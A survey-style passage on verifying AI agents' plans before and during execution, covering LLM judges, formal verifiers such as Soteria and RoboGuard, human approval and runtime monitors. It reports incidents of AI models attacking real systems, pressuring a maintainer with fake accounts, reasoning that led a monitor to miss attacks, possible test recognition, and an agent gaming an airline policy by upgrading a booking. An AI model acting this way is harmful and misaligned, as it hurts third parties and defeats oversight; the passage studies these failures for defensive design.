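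Data about harm can also mislead a checker. Bengio and colleagues compare the theory "this variable is 1 when harm occurs" with "this variable is 1 when someone records harm". Both theories make the same predictions while the records are accurate, so no number of accurate records can show which is right. Their predictions first differ when the recording fails, perhaps because an agent has tampered with it. A cautious checker that keeps both theories could block that first act of tampering if one of them counts tampering as harm.

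The 2024 paper leaves open how to compute these probabilities for realistic theories, and how to stop a planner from finding loopholes in the estimator. *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor* (Bengio, Richardson and colleagues, 2026) proposes training a single model to estimate such probabilities. Its training data would separate "someone claimed that the medicine is safe" from "the medicine is safe", so that the model treats what people write as evidence to explain. Training would never reward a prediction for its effects on the world, so the model would have no incentive to bias its estimates to favour an outcome.

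The checker in this design compares acting with abstaining. If p is the probability of harm when the system acts and q is the probability when it does nothing, the checker calculates

ln(p / (1 − p)) − ln(q / (1 − q))

and blocks the action if the result exceeds a limit. This matters in cases like the burning house. If breaking the door has a 10% chance of causing harm and doing nothing has a 95% chance, a fixed limit of 5% forbids the rescue. The comparison gives −5.1, and the rescue can go ahead.

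Bengio and colleagues prove that, under certain assumptions, training is unlikely to produce a model whose estimates conceal danger in a coordinated way. An important assumption, which they defend as plausible, is that dangerous models are very rare among those that training could produce. The result does not cover errors caused by too little data or computation, or people who misuse an accurate model. They specify what preparing the training data must achieve but give no algorithm for doing it. The LLM judges above have no such proof, but they are working systems, and this proposal is still a design.

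### Does a model that recognises harm avoid it?

A language model that can recognise a harmful plan may still propose or carry one out, as an incident in July 2026 suggests. During a cybersecurity test by the UK AI Security Institute, a government body, Anthropic's model Claude Mythos 5 submitted malicious code to a real software project and created fake accounts to pressure its maintainer. The institute reported that no harm resulted.

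The UK AI Security Institute (2026) then replayed the scenario in *Investigating alignment failures in AISI's incident*. Telling the model that the target was a real person with no connection to the test did not reduce the rate of attacks. Yet when asked separately about such an attack, the model often answered that it would be harmful, so it could make the judgement even though this did not determine its actions. The test ran with the model's cyber safeguards off, so the rate of attacks may not carry over to ordinary use.

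The result supports using a separate check. A model's judgment that an attack is harmful can prevent the attack only if another part of the system queries the model and blocks the action based on its answer. But a judge that often recognises harm may still accept some harmful plans, and it may answer differently when a plan describes the attack as a routine update. Newer Claude models attacked less in the replays but also stated more often that they were being tested, so some of the improvement may come from recognising the test.

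Adding more models does not necessarily help. *Aligning AI Teams* (Srinivasan et al., 2026) compared teams of agents with single agents on software and consulting tasks. The teams could act less safely, largely because each agent checked less and more often ignored problems or passed them on. Having the agents criticise one another's work did not reliably fix this, but having a coordinator publish a safety specification helped, as did naming one agent as safety lead. A plan filter likewise makes one component responsible for checking.

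### Human reviewers

Recall and precision also apply to the verdicts of people who approve plans. *Plan-Then-Execute* (He et al., 2025) had 248 people use a language-model agent for six everyday tasks, such as booking a flight or paying a credit card bill. The agent wrote a plan and then carried it out in a simulation. This worked well when the plan was good and the user was suitably involved in carrying it out, but people easily placed too much trust in plans that only looked plausible.

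This resembles the mistake with the dinner bill, where each detail the agent checked supported a wrong conclusion. Writing down possible faults before looking at the evidence might help people, as it helped BlackSwan, but Oh and colleagues tried it only with language models.

Frequent requests make careful review harder. Anthropic reported in 2026 that users of its coding agent, Claude Code, approve 93% of the agent's requests for permission. That figure does not measure how well users judge the requests. If 2% of requests are harmful, a careful user could refuse 7% of all requests and stop every harmful one. A user who refuses 7% at random would have the same approval rate but let through 93% of the harmful requests. A developer could tell these users apart by planting requests known to be harmful, in a setting where approval has no effect, and counting how many each user refuses.

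Human reviewers have knowledge that a judge may lack. The person who hosted the dinner may remember who cancelled, even if no message records it. Oh and colleagues found that BlackSwan can raise the same doubt repeatedly when an instruction is ambiguous, and they suggest passing such doubts to the user. The user would then see fewer, more specific requests. "Did everyone on the invitation come?" is easier to answer correctly than "May I send these six payment requests?"

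## What do systems that combine language models with formal verifiers achieve?

In systems that combine language models with formal verifiers, the language model interprets requests in ordinary language and proposes plans, and a formal tool, such as a model checker or theorem prover, decides whether each plan obeys the rules. A program can check from a record whether an agent looked up a reservation before cancelling it, and will give the same answer every time, though only the host of a dinner may know whether everyone invited came.

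The formal tool needs the rules as formulas, and in most of these systems a language model writes those too. The designs differ mainly in who checks the formulas before the tool uses them.

### Rules in the prompt or in a program

*Plug in the Safety Chip* (Yang, Raman and colleagues, 2023) compared two designs on 20 simulated household tasks. Each task came with up to five rules, such as "You must close the fridge if you have ever opened it." The simpler design put the rules in GPT-4's instructions and relied on the model to follow them. In the other, GPT-4 translated the rules into temporal logic, and an automaton built from the formulas blocked any action that would violate them.

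| How the system used the rules | Runs with no violation, rules about rooms | Runs with no violation, rules about rooms and objects |
|---|---|---|
| Not at all | 38% | 30% |
| In the model's instructions | 56% | 56% |
| Automaton, nobody checked the formulas | 84% | 94% |
| Automaton, experts checked the formulas | 100% | 100% |

The systems in the last two rows use the same kind of automaton, so the difference between them comes from mistranslated rules. Mistranslation also lowered task completion, from 98% of the room tasks with checked formulas to 76% with unchecked ones. In tests on a real robot with up to ten rules, the version with rules in its instructions broke at least one rule in every run that had more than five.

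GPT-4 is several generations old, but later experiments support the same conclusion. In *VerAct*, Nguyen ran 28,080 episodes with four language models. Having the models verify their own actions lowered performance by 41%, mainly because they made mistakes about time (62.9%) or arithmetic (33.5%). When a symbolic program verified the actions instead, the agents succeeded in 80.1% of episodes and broke no constraints. A program is well suited to checking rules such as a limit on the total dose of a medicine, because it adds up the doses correctly every time.

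The benefit of a formal check also depends on how many mistakes the planner makes. Bui and colleagues measured gains in their household simulator, but only the gain for the planner with no checks of its own was statistically significant.

### How Soteria checks a flight cancellation

*Soteria* is a recent and unusually complete example. Before the agent handles any requests, a language model drafts formulas from an airline's policy and the descriptions of the agent's tools. People then go through the policy clause by clause, correcting the formulas and adding missing ones. This took a few hours for each of three sets of tasks and produced 24 formulas for the airline.

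One of the airline's rules is that the agent must confirm, before cancelling a reservation, that the passenger has not already flown any part of it:

∀c: Cancel. ∃c′: No-Flown. c′ ≺ c ∧ c′.reservation = c.reservation ∧ c′.result = true

This formula requires that before every call c that cancels a reservation, an earlier call c′ to the tool No-Flown returned "true" for the same reservation. The formulas for the medicine cabinet dealt only with the order of events. This one also compares the data in the two calls, so checking one reservation does not allow the agent to cancel another.

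A user now asks the agent to cancel reservation RES123, and the language model writes a plan in a small programming language:

1. Look up the reservation.
2. Calculate the hours since the booking.
3. If the result is 24 or less, go to step 4. Otherwise, refuse.
4. Cancel the reservation.

The plan follows the airline's 24-hour rule but skips the No-Flown check. A passenger could book a flight in the morning, take it at noon and cancel it in the afternoon. The cancellation tool would allow this because it does not enforce the policy.

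Soteria then passes the plan's verification conditions to Dafny. By step 4, the plan must have established facts that imply everything the cancellation tool requires of its inputs. The plan must also never get stuck at step 3, which holds because every number of hours is either at most 24 or more than 24. If the model had written "less than 24" and "more than 24", a booking exactly 24 hours old would have matched neither case, and Dafny would have rejected the plan.

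To check the policy rules, Soteria adds a numbered log for each tool that a formula mentions. Each entry records the inputs and result of one call. On the path that ends in a cancellation, the Cancel log has one entry and the No-Flown log has none, so the earlier No-Flown call that the formula requires is missing. Dafny reports the failure without anyone having to devise a test reservation that would expose it.

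Soteria sends the failed rule back to the language model with advice on fixing it, and the model can retry up to eight times. Here the model needs to add a call to No-Flown after the look-up. The formula requires the answer "true", so the plan must also refuse if the passenger has already flown. The new plan then goes through all the checks again.

Short plans are easier to get right, so Soteria gives the model sub-plans, already verified by Dafny, for standard procedures such as cancelling and refunding. With these, 65 of 68 plans by GPT-5.4-mini passed within the retry limit, compared with 38 of 60 when the model had to write everything itself. Soteria also rejects any plan that contains a loop, so it doesn't need to find loop invariants. If no version of a plan passes, the system uses the one that came closest and warns the executor about the rules it could not prove.

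A strict mode accepts only fully verified plans and allows only the actions in them. The experiments used a looser mode, in which the executor may call any tool but a runtime monitor checks each call before it runs. The monitor adds the proposed call to the list of calls so far and evaluates the formulas on the result. If the executor tries to cancel without the No-Flown check, the monitor blocks the call and reports the missing step.

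The monitor cannot enforce a rule that requires a later action, such as reading a file back after writing it. For such rules, Soteria relies on verifying the whole plan in advance, which can establish that every path includes the later action.

### What Soteria achieved

*Soteria* was tested on 207 tasks: 50 for an airline, 114 for an online shop, and 43 computer tasks involving files, documents and the command line. The baselines were an agent with no guard, one with a language model judging each call, and two with rule-based runtime monitors.

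With Soteria, all four models tested had 100% *conformance*, the share of tasks in which a model violates no formula. No alternative did better than 93% on any set of tasks. On the airline tasks, the four models together committed 93 violations without a guard, 82 with the language-model judge, and 50 and 60 with the two rule-based monitors.

A guard can also achieve high conformance by blocking every action, so the safe success rate matters more. This is the share of tasks the agent completed correctly without breaking a rule.

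| Model | Airline: Soteria (best alternative) | Shop: Soteria (best alternative) | Computer tasks: Soteria (best alternative) |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4-mini | 60.0% (50.0%) | 35.1% (20.2%) | 11.6% (2.3%) |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 62.0% (36.0%) | 45.6% (38.6%) | 16.3% (2.3%) |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 70.0% (30.0%) | 56.1% (31.6%) | 9.3% (4.7%) |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 88.0% (56.0%) | 90.4% (46.5%) | 18.6% (11.6%) |

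The improvements range from 4.7 to 43.9 percentage points, with the largest for Opus 4.6 in the shop. Without a guard, Opus completed 53.5% of the shop tasks, and 46.5% without a violation. With Soteria, it completed 90.4%, all without a violation. About 37 of the 43.9 points therefore come from completing more tasks, and 7 from avoiding violations.

In one of those tasks, a customer wanted to exchange an item. The unguarded model made 11 calls to look up the customer, the order and the product, then transferred the customer to a human without making the exchange. Soteria's plan specified the action to take and its inputs. Even an unverified plan can help in this way. On the airline tasks, writing a plan first raised GPT-5.4-mini's safe success rate from 34% to 44%.

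Soteria had a less favourable effect on computer tasks. It lowered Opus's completion rate from 30.2% without a guard to 18.6%, and Haiku's from 16.3% to 9.3%. Both models' safe success rates still rose, because more than half of the tasks they had completed without a guard involved a violation.

To separate the effects of the components, the researchers added them one at a time on the airline tasks:

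| Configuration | GPT-5.4-mini: violations | GPT-5.4-mini: safe success | Gemini 3 Flash: violations | Gemini 3 Flash: safe success |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plan without verification | 13 | 44% | 27 | 32% |
| With verification | 10 | 46% | 24 | 32% |
| With ready-made sub-plans as well | 12 | 50% | 22 | 38% |
| With the runtime monitor as well | 0 | 60% | 0 | 62% |

Verifying the plan before execution prevented three violations for each model, and the runtime monitor eliminated the rest. Violations could still occur after plan verification because some plans ran without having passed every check, and an executor can depart from a plan that has passed.

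The monitor blocks calls that would break a formula, and the researchers counted violations of the same formulas. The result shows that the monitor works as designed without making the agent useless, but the zeros in the last row are not an independent measure of safety.

The figures for success are also less certain than those for conformance. The main results come from a single run of each task. The researchers repeated the airline tasks five times with GPT-5.4-mini, allowing three retries instead of eight to save money. Soteria's safe success rate averaged 50.8%, against 48.0% for AgentSpec, the better of the two rule-based monitors, and the confidence intervals overlapped. The ten-point lead in the table may therefore be partly due to chance or to the extra retries. Soteria had no violations in the five runs, while AgentSpec averaged 4.4 per run.

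Soteria costs more in conversations because it writes a new plan every time the customer replies. An airline task with GPT-5.4-mini cost 12.5 cents, compared with 3.1 cents without a guard. The computer tasks need only one plan each, which can save money by cutting wasted steps. With Opus, their average cost fell from 97 cents to 43 cents.

### Formulas written on the spot

Having people check an airline's formulas is practical because the same policy applies to every customer. But a robot in an unfamiliar building needs rules about particular doors and people, and nobody can write those rules before the robot has found the doors and people. *Safety Guardrails for LLM-Enabled Robots* (Ravichandran, Robey and colleagues, 2025) presents RoboGuard, a system built for this situation. It starts from three general rules: respect privacy, do not physically harm anyone, and stay away from hazardous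 areas.

While the robot works, it builds a map of the places and objects around it. A language model reads the map, separately from the model that plans, and reasons about each general rule in turn. For a map with a person, a drill and a doorway, it produced these formulas:

- □¬goto(person): never go to the person, because this could cause a collision.
- □¬inspect(drill): never inspect the drill, because it could hurt someone.
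- □(goto(doorway) → ◇¬goto(doorway)): after going to the doorway, leave it, so as not to block it.

RoboGuard then builds an automaton from the formulas and runs the proposed plan through it. The robot carries out only a plan that passes.

In simulated tests designed to produce harmful behaviour, RoboGuard cut the execution of unsafe plans from 92% to below 2.5%, and the robot still completed all its safe tasks. The 92% is a worst case; the unguarded planner complied with only 1.25% of direct requests for something harmful. In tests tailored to RoboGuard, the rate of unsafe plans rose to as much as 5.2%.

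The model wrote better formulas when it reasoned first. In the office-building tests, 4.3% of the unsafe plans passed the check when the model reasoned before writing the formulas, compared with 12.8% when it didn't. In one example without reasoning, the formula left out the person and banned the doorway entirely. The automaton works the same way with or without the reasoning, so Ravichandran and colleagues attribute the increase to worse formulas.

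A model can also reason well and still write a bad formula. For the doorway, the model reasoned that the robot "must leave immediately", but its formula used "eventually", which requires only that the robot leave at some point. A robot that blocked the doorway for an hour and then moved on would satisfy the formula. In Soteria, a person would have had a chance to notice this, but RoboGuard writes new formulas as the map changes, and nobody reviews them.

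The map can also be wrong. In a test with a real robot, the map at first contained no people, so RoboGuard had no formula about them. When the robot detected a person, RoboGuard wrote such a formula and blocked the plan to drive into them. It would not have protected someone the camera had missed.

*Bridging LLM Planning Agents and Formal Methods* leaves even more to the language model, which writes both the state graph and the goal formula for the model checker NuSMV. The researchers compared NuSMV's verdicts with the language model's own answers when they simply asked it whether each plan was valid:

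| Method | Correct verdicts | Share of accepted plans that were valid | Share of valid plans accepted | No verdict |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 with NuSMV | 95.9% | 99.4% | 93.3% | 6.9% |
| GPT-5 alone | 99.6% | 99.7% | 99.7% | 0% |
| GPT-4o with NuSMV | 52.1% | 59.2% | 45.5% | 34.6% |
| GPT-4o alone | 80.4% | 97.0% | 68.0% | 0% |

Adding the formal tool NuSMV made both models less accurate. For GPT-5, almost all of the difference came from rejecting valid plans. Its F1 score, which combines precision and recall, was 96.3% with NuSMV and 99.65% without it. The first three columns exclude cases with no verdict, in which NuSMV could not read the translation.

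This seems to contradict Nguyen, where language models did badly at checking, but the tasks were different. Nguyen's models had to check their own actions during a task, while here the model judged a finished plan against preconditions it was given in full. A formal tool also cannot correct bad translations. In Soteria, Dafny works from formulas that people have checked, whereas NuSMV in this experiment had only the language model's translations, so any mistranslation could lead to a wrong verdict.

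Checking a plan with NuSMV leaves a formal model that an engineer can inspect, whereas a verdict of "valid" from GPT-5 alone does not. Inspection is worthwhile because some of GPT-5's translations of plans passed the check without fully reflecting the plan's intent.

Developers can avoid this problem by building the formal model themselves. *Guardian Angels in the Wild* does so for 200 scenarios involving self-driving cars, insulin delivery, household devices and meetings. The language model submits a complete plan in a fixed format, and a simulator tests whether it is safe and physically possible before anything happens. This approach suits a device such as an insulin pump, whose behaviour engineers can describe in advance, but developers have to build a simulator for every new kind of task.

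### Letting users check the formulas

VeriPlan, by Lee and colleagues, asks users to check the rules themselves, because someone planning a dinner party has no specialist or simulator to do it. A language model extracts rules from the user's request, translates them into temporal logic, and translates them back into English. The user confirms each rule or asks for another attempt, and uses a slider to set how strict it should be. A model checker then tests the plan against the rules, and the planner can try again if the plan breaks a strict rule.

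Twelve people tried the system on two of three problems: moving a quarrelling family through a hospital, cooking for a dinner party, and scheduling a busy week. They rated the full system significantly higher than a language model alone for the quality of its plans, its usefulness and their own satisfaction. Ratings for ease of use did not differ significantly. Without the step in which users confirm the rules, five participants gave up after at most two attempts because the system's version of the rules was wrong and they could not correct it.

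These are user ratings, and the study did not measure whether the final plans were correct. People may feel more confident about a plan because they have approved its rules, even if the formulas do not match what they approved. In VeriPlan's template, the formula for "There is a dinner party on Wednesday 6:00PM" uses "eventually" for the party, so a plan that holds the party on Friday would satisfy it. A user who reads only the English version cannot see this.

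Ten participants said the sliders helped them express their needs, and one set the rule against travelling alone to 70% to negotiate with the system. But four did not know what effect a given percentage would have. VeriPlan tests a random sample of the rules, in which less strict rules appear less often, so the checker may miss a plan that breaks one of them. Like the PDDL3 user who has to put a number on a clean truck, participants had to choose a number, but they were not told what it did.

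### What conformance measures

If the formulas are weak, an agent can reach 100% conformance and still do things that the people who wrote them would object to. For example, one of the 41 formulas for *Soteria*'s computer tasks requires the recipient of an email to contain the character "@", so an agent can satisfy it while sending a confidential file to the wrong person.

Even formulas that people have checked can differ from the policy behind them. The airline pays each passenger $100 for a cancelled flight and $50 for a delayed one. As the paper lists them, the formulas require that the flight be cancelled or delayed and that the payment per passenger be one of these two amounts, but they do not connect the amount to the reason. An agent could pay a couple $200 for a delayed flight, twice what the policy allows, and its conformance would still be 100%.

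The researchers describe a subtler case. A user asked an unguarded agent to cancel two reservations. The airline allows business-class passengers to cancel, so the agent upgraded one reservation to business class and then cancelled it. The policy does not permit this workaround, but the benchmark gave the agent full credit because it had made the expected cancellations. Soteria would have blocked the cancellation, but only because the agent never checked whether the passenger had flown. The formula on who may cancel is satisfied if an earlier look-up showed a business-class cabin. An agent that upgraded the reservation, looked it up again and ran the No-Flown check would therefore satisfy both cancellation formulas.

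Better formulas could close these gaps. When the researchers audited their results, they corrected some wrong formulas and added missing ones, so some errors had got past the first manual check.

Other objections concern the policy itself or what it leaves out. Suppose a passenger cancels without realising that she is giving up the last seat home before a funeral. A considerate human agent might ask whether she is sure. None of the 24 formulas covers this, so an agent gets the same score whether or not it asks. An airline could also adopt a much harsher policy, have it translated correctly, and get 100% again. Conformance is therefore evidence about values only to the extent that the formulas express those values.

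High conformance does not show that an agent is useful. With one of the rule-based monitors, GPT-5.4-mini had 93% conformance on the computer tasks, the highest of any alternative to Soteria, but it completed only one of the 43 tasks and broke a rule in doing so.

### How strong is the evidence?

In August 2026, Dantas and colleagues graded nine of the field's main claims with GRADE, a system that medical researchers use to rate evidence. In their version, every claim starts at "high" and drops one level for each of four possible weaknesses in its evidence: limitations in how the researchers ran or reported a study, conflicting results, a setting too unlike real use, and too little data. Seven of the nine ended at "very low", the lowest level.

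One of the seven claims, based on two studies, is that runtime enforcement achieves 100% conformance in restricted domains. Others concern how quickly workflows can be checked and how rarely systems succeed safely after a monitor blocks actions. "Very low" means that larger studies would probably produce a substantially different figure, not that the claim is false.

The two best-supported claims, both rated "moderate", are that none of 16 agents scored above 60% on a broad safety test and that language models write temporal logic with valid syntax more than 90% of the time. Neither claim is about whether verification makes agents safer.

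One limitation of the review is that a single reviewer selected its 38 studies, although three authors later screened a repeated search and agreed well with one another (multi-rater kappa of 0.81). GRADE normally starts observational studies at "low", and readers who prefer that rule can lower every rating by one level, except those already at the lowest.

The review's search for studies ended in May 2026, before Soteria appeared. By the review's criteria, Soteria has fewer weaknesses than most earlier work. Its code is public, it tests models from three companies, and it reports the variation between runs for at least one setting. But it is still a single study with simulated customers, which would lower its rating by two levels, to "low".

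Testing more tasks and more models would raise that rating, but the same formulas would still both guide the system and measure its success. A reviewer who had never seen the formulas could count violations independently by checking records of the agent's actions against the airline's policy, and would have a good chance of noticing $200 paid for a delay.

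## Does an approved plan stay safe when it is carried out?

Even a correct verdict can fail to protect anyone, because what happens after the check depends on the real world and on whoever carries out the plan. Suppose a care robot has an approved plan to unlock the medicine cabinet, give a patient one tablet and lock the cabinet again. The plan could still go wrong in four ways:

- **The action model is wrong.** In the model, turning the key always locks the cabinet. In reality the bolt catches only if the door is fully shut, so the robot turns the key and leaves the cabinet open.
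- **The world changes.** After the check, a nurse gives the patient the same tablet. The robot then gives a second one.
- **The executor departs from the plan.** The robot gives the tablet, answers a call from another room and never comes back to lock the cabinet.
- **The plan leaves details for later.** "Give one tablet" doesn't specify where to put the packet in the meantime, and the robot leaves it within a child's reach.

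Software agents have the same problems. The plan verification in *Soteria* assumes that every tool behaves as its formal description predicts. If a refund tool is described as refunding one ticket but refunds the whole booking, a verified plan can pay out too much. A runtime monitor can catch many departures from the plan, as Soteria's did on the airline tasks, but one that uses the same wrong description would also allow the refund.

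### A false premise

In September 2026, Anthropic published an assessment of four incidents in which its Claude models broke into real outside systems during cybersecurity tests. The models were told to attack a fictional target in a simulation with no internet access, but a misconfiguration had left them connected to the internet. These incidents were separate from the July incident at the UK AI Security Institute.

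If a checker had received one of these models' plans, a rule against attacking outside systems, and the same false information about the connection, it could have approved the plan without any error in its reasoning. According to that information, the model could not reach an outside system. Anthropic tested monitors rather than plan checkers, but one result supports this inference. A language model that reviews records of finished work flagged only about 1% of the actions of Claude Mythos 5, the model in the most serious incident. Mythos 5's written reasoning repeatedly described the environment as simulated, which led the monitor to classify the activity as allowed. When the researchers removed the reasoning and left only the messages, actions and results, the monitor flagged about 50%.

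The false premise does not fully explain the attacks. In July, Anthropic described the first three incidents as closer to operational failures because the models appeared to take their targets for part of the simulation. The September assessment withdrew that explanation and found that the models had interpreted evidence in ways that justified continuing. When researchers replayed the Mythos 5 incident with clearer signs that the systems were real, the model still attacked and stopped only when the evidence was unambiguous. Claude Opus 4.7 recognised that its target was a real company but assumed that the company was part of the exercise because it shared the fictional target's name.

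A checker would be safer with rules that do not depend on the premise. None of the instructions specified which systems the models were allowed to attack. A rule that permits attacks only on listed machines would reject an attack on any other machine, real or simulated. The list would have to identify machines by something more reliable than the owner's name.

### How long an approval lasts

A premise can also be true during the check and false by the time the system acts. Shraga, Eshel and Gorelik (2026), in *Approved Too Late*, measured how often this happens in simulated systems that adjust their own settings, such as a wireless sensor network meant to keep its data losses below 10%. A controller proposes an action and a checker approves it, but conditions keep changing until the action takes effect. If the controller works in steps of a quarter of a second and approval takes two seconds,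 the action arrives eight steps late.

The researchers took actions that were acceptable when proposed and checked them again under the conditions eight steps later. In the five simulators, between 3.4% and 24.7% of the approved actions were no longer acceptable. Both checks used an exact rule, so the original approvals had been correct when issued. The test covered only single actions, and a long plan is at greater risk because its last action may run hours after the check.

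Shraga and colleagues propose giving each approval an expiry time, estimated as

steps until expiry ≈ distance from the limit / recent change per step

If the network is losing 6% of its data, the limit is 10%, and losses have been changing by about one percentage point per step, the approval lasts four steps. If an action would take effect after eight steps, its approval would have expired by then, so the system uses a fallback instead. With this rule, the share of expired approvals fell to between 0% and 1.8%.

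Shraga and colleagues measured the expiry rule's effect on performance only for the sensor network, where average performance did not change. Giving every approval the same fixed lifetime made performance worse because the system discarded approvals that were still valid. The expiry estimate relies on recent changes, so a sudden jump can still invalidate an approval before it expires. The fallback also has to be safe, and doing nothing may be unsafe. A robot that lets its approval lapse because a nurse might have given the tablet could leave the patient without medicine.

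### Combining approved plans

Another approved plan can also change the conditions on which an approval depends. Yang, Ward and colleagues (2024), in *Joint Verification and Refinement of Language Models for Safety-Constrained Planning*, set out to prove that combinations of verified robot programs keep their safety specifications. A language model wrote short driving programs, such as "go straight" and "turn left", and a model checker tested each one. One of the rules was

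□(pedestrian → ○¬drive)

where ○ means "in the next state". If the robot sees a pedestrian, it must not drive in the next state. One program failed because it would stop for a pedestrian and then drive on without looking for another.

The theorem covers *safety properties*, which are rules that a trace can break beyond repair. Once the robot has driven at a pedestrian, nothing it does later can undo the violation. The rule "after giving a dose, lock the cabinet" is different if the robot keeps working indefinitely, because it could always lock the cabinet later. For a safety property, the theorem has two conditions for running program 1 and then program 2:

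1. Each program satisfies the property on its own.
2. The join creates no violation. If the trace so far is acceptable, it must remain acceptable after adding the state in which program 1 hands over and the state in which program 2 begins.

Yang and colleagues conclude that the combined program then satisfies the property, and that a chain of any number of programs joined this way does too. For example, "turn left" can follow "go straight" only if "turn left" never begins by driving when "go straight" has ended with a pedestrian in view.

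The argument works for the pedestrian rule because that rule compares only neighbouring states. A violation would have to occur within program 1, within program 2 or at the join, and the two conditions exclude all of these. A limit on a total is another kind of rule. Suppose a company allows its payment agent to spend at most 1,000 a day, and a checker examines each plan separately:

| Plan | Paid by this plan | Per-plan verdict | Total paid that day |
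|---|---|---|---|
| A: open an invoice, pay 600, log out | 600 | pass | 600 |
| B: open another invoice, pay 600, log out | 600 | pass | 1,200 |

Both conditions of the theorem hold. Each plan stays below 1,000 on its own, and no payment occurs at the join, where the agent logs out and opens another invoice. Yet together the plans exceed the limit by 200. The proof fails here because it treats program 2 as if nothing had happened before it began. The theorem is therefore too broad, although it holds for the rules in the paper's examples, which span at most one step.

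The checker can enforce the daily limit if the starting state includes the amount already spent. After plan A spends 600, plan B starts at 600, reaches 1,200 and fails the check. But if the checker examines both plans before either runs, both start at 0 and pass. To prevent this, the checker would have to reserve 600 as soon as it approves plan A, and keep a single record covering all the agents that can spend the money.

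### Checking the details in a simulator

Many plans leave out details that determine whether they are safe. *SENTINEL* (Zhan, Wang and colleagues, 2026) gives two rules for a robot that cooks: if it turns the oven on, it must eventually turn it off, and paper towels must never be near the oven while it is on. A checker can test the first rule from the list of steps, but not the second, because the plan does not specify how far the towels are from the oven.

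SENTINEL tests household robots at more than one level. It first checks their plans against rules in temporal logic. Then a language model turns the plans into detailed actions, and a simulator with physical objects runs them. The same request can lead to different actions, so the researchers sampled five attempts at each task and merged them into a tree. A safety rule had to hold on every branch.

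| Model | Plans that were safe and reached the goal | Simulated runs that were safe and reached the goal |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 67.7% | 30.8% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 84.6% | 11.1% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 76.3% | 15.2% |
| DeepSeek-V3.1 | 88.8% | 15.0% |

The two columns come from different tasks in different simulators, so the drop does not measure how many safe plans became unsafe. Plan scores were a poor guide to execution, since GPT-5 scored lowest on plans and highest in simulated runs. Including the formal rules in the models' instructions raised GPT-5's share of safe and successful runs from 22.9% to 30.8%, but lowered the share for the other three models.

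In one run, the plan was for the robot to pick up a wine bottle and then open an overhead cabinet. This looked safe, but in the simulator the robot caused a collision when it opened the cabinet with the bottle in its hand. Reversing the steps might not help, because the open cabinet door could then block the way to the bottle.

Results were even worse on tasks with a lit candle. GPT-5 made 100 attempts across 20 of these tasks, and none was both safe and successful. In one attempt, the plan was to carry the candle to another surface. A separate navigation program set the route without accounting for fire, and it led the robot past a towel.

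Simulation fills in such details before the plan is carried out in the real world, but five attempts can easily miss a rare accident. A simulator is also a more detailed action model, and it can be wrong about how real objects move or what a real camera detects. Zhan and colleagues accordingly present SENTINEL as a way to find faults before deployment, not as a guarantee of real-world safety.

### Checking again during execution

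A system can also recheck a plan when circumstances change. *Guardian Angels in the Wild*, the benchmark of 200 everyday scenarios with simulators, specifies events in each scenario that should trigger a new plan. For example, a traffic jam might delay a meal and make the planned insulin dose unsafe. The leading language models did well on the easy and medium scenarios but much worse on hard ones with several devices. A language model used as a judge agreed with people about easy scenarios but consistently overrated plans for the hard, safety-critical ones. Replacing the simulator with such a judge would therefore weaken the check in the scenarios where mistakes are most dangerous.

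Bui and colleagues check every step against the current state just before the robot acts. In tests with four language models on 38 tasks, this stopped 206 actions whose preconditions were not met, such as putting something into a closed container. In a separate household simulator, more plans could be executed with the checker, but plans were no more likely to achieve the right goal.

The SENTINEL experiments also suggest that getting new information during a task helps. The models in the table above wrote all their actions in advance. Other agents received a camera image after each step and chose the next action. On short tasks, GPT-5's share of safe and successful runs was about the same either way (51.4% and 51.9%). On long tasks, it was 3.7% with actions written in advance and 30.8% with images. The experiment does not separate the effect of seeing images from the effect of choosing one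 action at a time.

The more often a system rechecks its plan, the more it resembles a runtime monitor. If it chooses and checks one action at a time, there is no complete plan to check. Suppose the care robot's battery is too low for it to unlock the cabinet, give the tablet and lock up again. A monitor would let the robot unlock the cabinet, because that action is safe on its own, and the battery would run out with the cabinet open. A check of the whole plan would have rejected it at the start. Dantas and colleagues describe this as a general weakness of enforcement: it may block individual unsafe actions without making the whole task safe.

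Zhan and colleagues tried a simple monitor for the candle tasks. Whenever the robot was holding a lit candle and a flammable object came into view nearby, the monitor made the robot put out the candle. This prevented some fires, but the tasks still failed in most cases, partly because the robot did not see objects behind it or outside the camera's view. The monitor would also put out the candle when a task needed it lit on a table with flammable objects. A planner could have the robot clear the table first, but the monitor only reacts once the candle is there.

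A system can catch more problems before they happen by rechecking all the remaining steps after each change. For a plan of 30 actions, checking the rest of the plan before every action takes 465 action checks instead of 30. A small symbolic checker can do this almost instantly, but a language-model judge or a detailed simulator could be slow and expensive.

The new check must also account for what has already happened. Suppose a call interrupts the robot after it has given the dose and moved away from the patient, and its new plan is just to leave. If the checker restarts the cabinet rule's automaton from its initial state, the plan passes because it contains no dose. The checker has to carry over the obligation to lock the cabinet, as well as the 600 already spent.

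Even a correct check may come too late to prevent harm. Rejecting the plan before the robot begins keeps the cabinet locked, but stopping the robot after it has opened the cabinet leaves the medicine within reach. Besides a check that can stop the robot, the system therefore needs a safe way to finish or withdraw.

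## What happens after a plan is rejected?

A rejected plan does no harm, but it doesn't help anyone either. If a checker rejects a care robot's plan because the robot would leave the medicine cabinet open, the patient still needs a tablet. The system can respond in five ways:

| Response | Care robot example | Main cost |
|---|---|---|
| Stop | The robot gives no tablet | The patient goes without |
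| Ask a person | A nurse decides whether the plan may run | The nurse's time, and the risk of a careless approval |
| Return the fault for repair | The model adds a step to lock the cabinet | More computation, and the repair may fail |
| Draw another plan | The model starts again from the request | Another chance for the checker to make a mistake |
| Substitute an action | The system adds the locking step itself | The new action may not be what the user wanted |

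*AgentSpec* (2025), a language for writing runtime rules, lets developers attach a response to each rule. The options are to stop the agent, ask the user, run a predefined action or have the model correct itself.

### Stopping or asking a person

Stopping an agent's harmful actions can also stop useful work, and how much varies by domain. *LEANGUARD* (Sankar, Ganguly and colleagues, 2026) tested a checker that let agents read records but blocked every action that would change one. The success rate of direct attacks, in which someone instructs the agent to do something harmful, fell from 57.9% to 5.9%. But the share of harmless tasks the agents completed also fell, from 53.1% to 12.5%. In telecom, where harmless tasks rarely require changes, completion stayed at about 75%.

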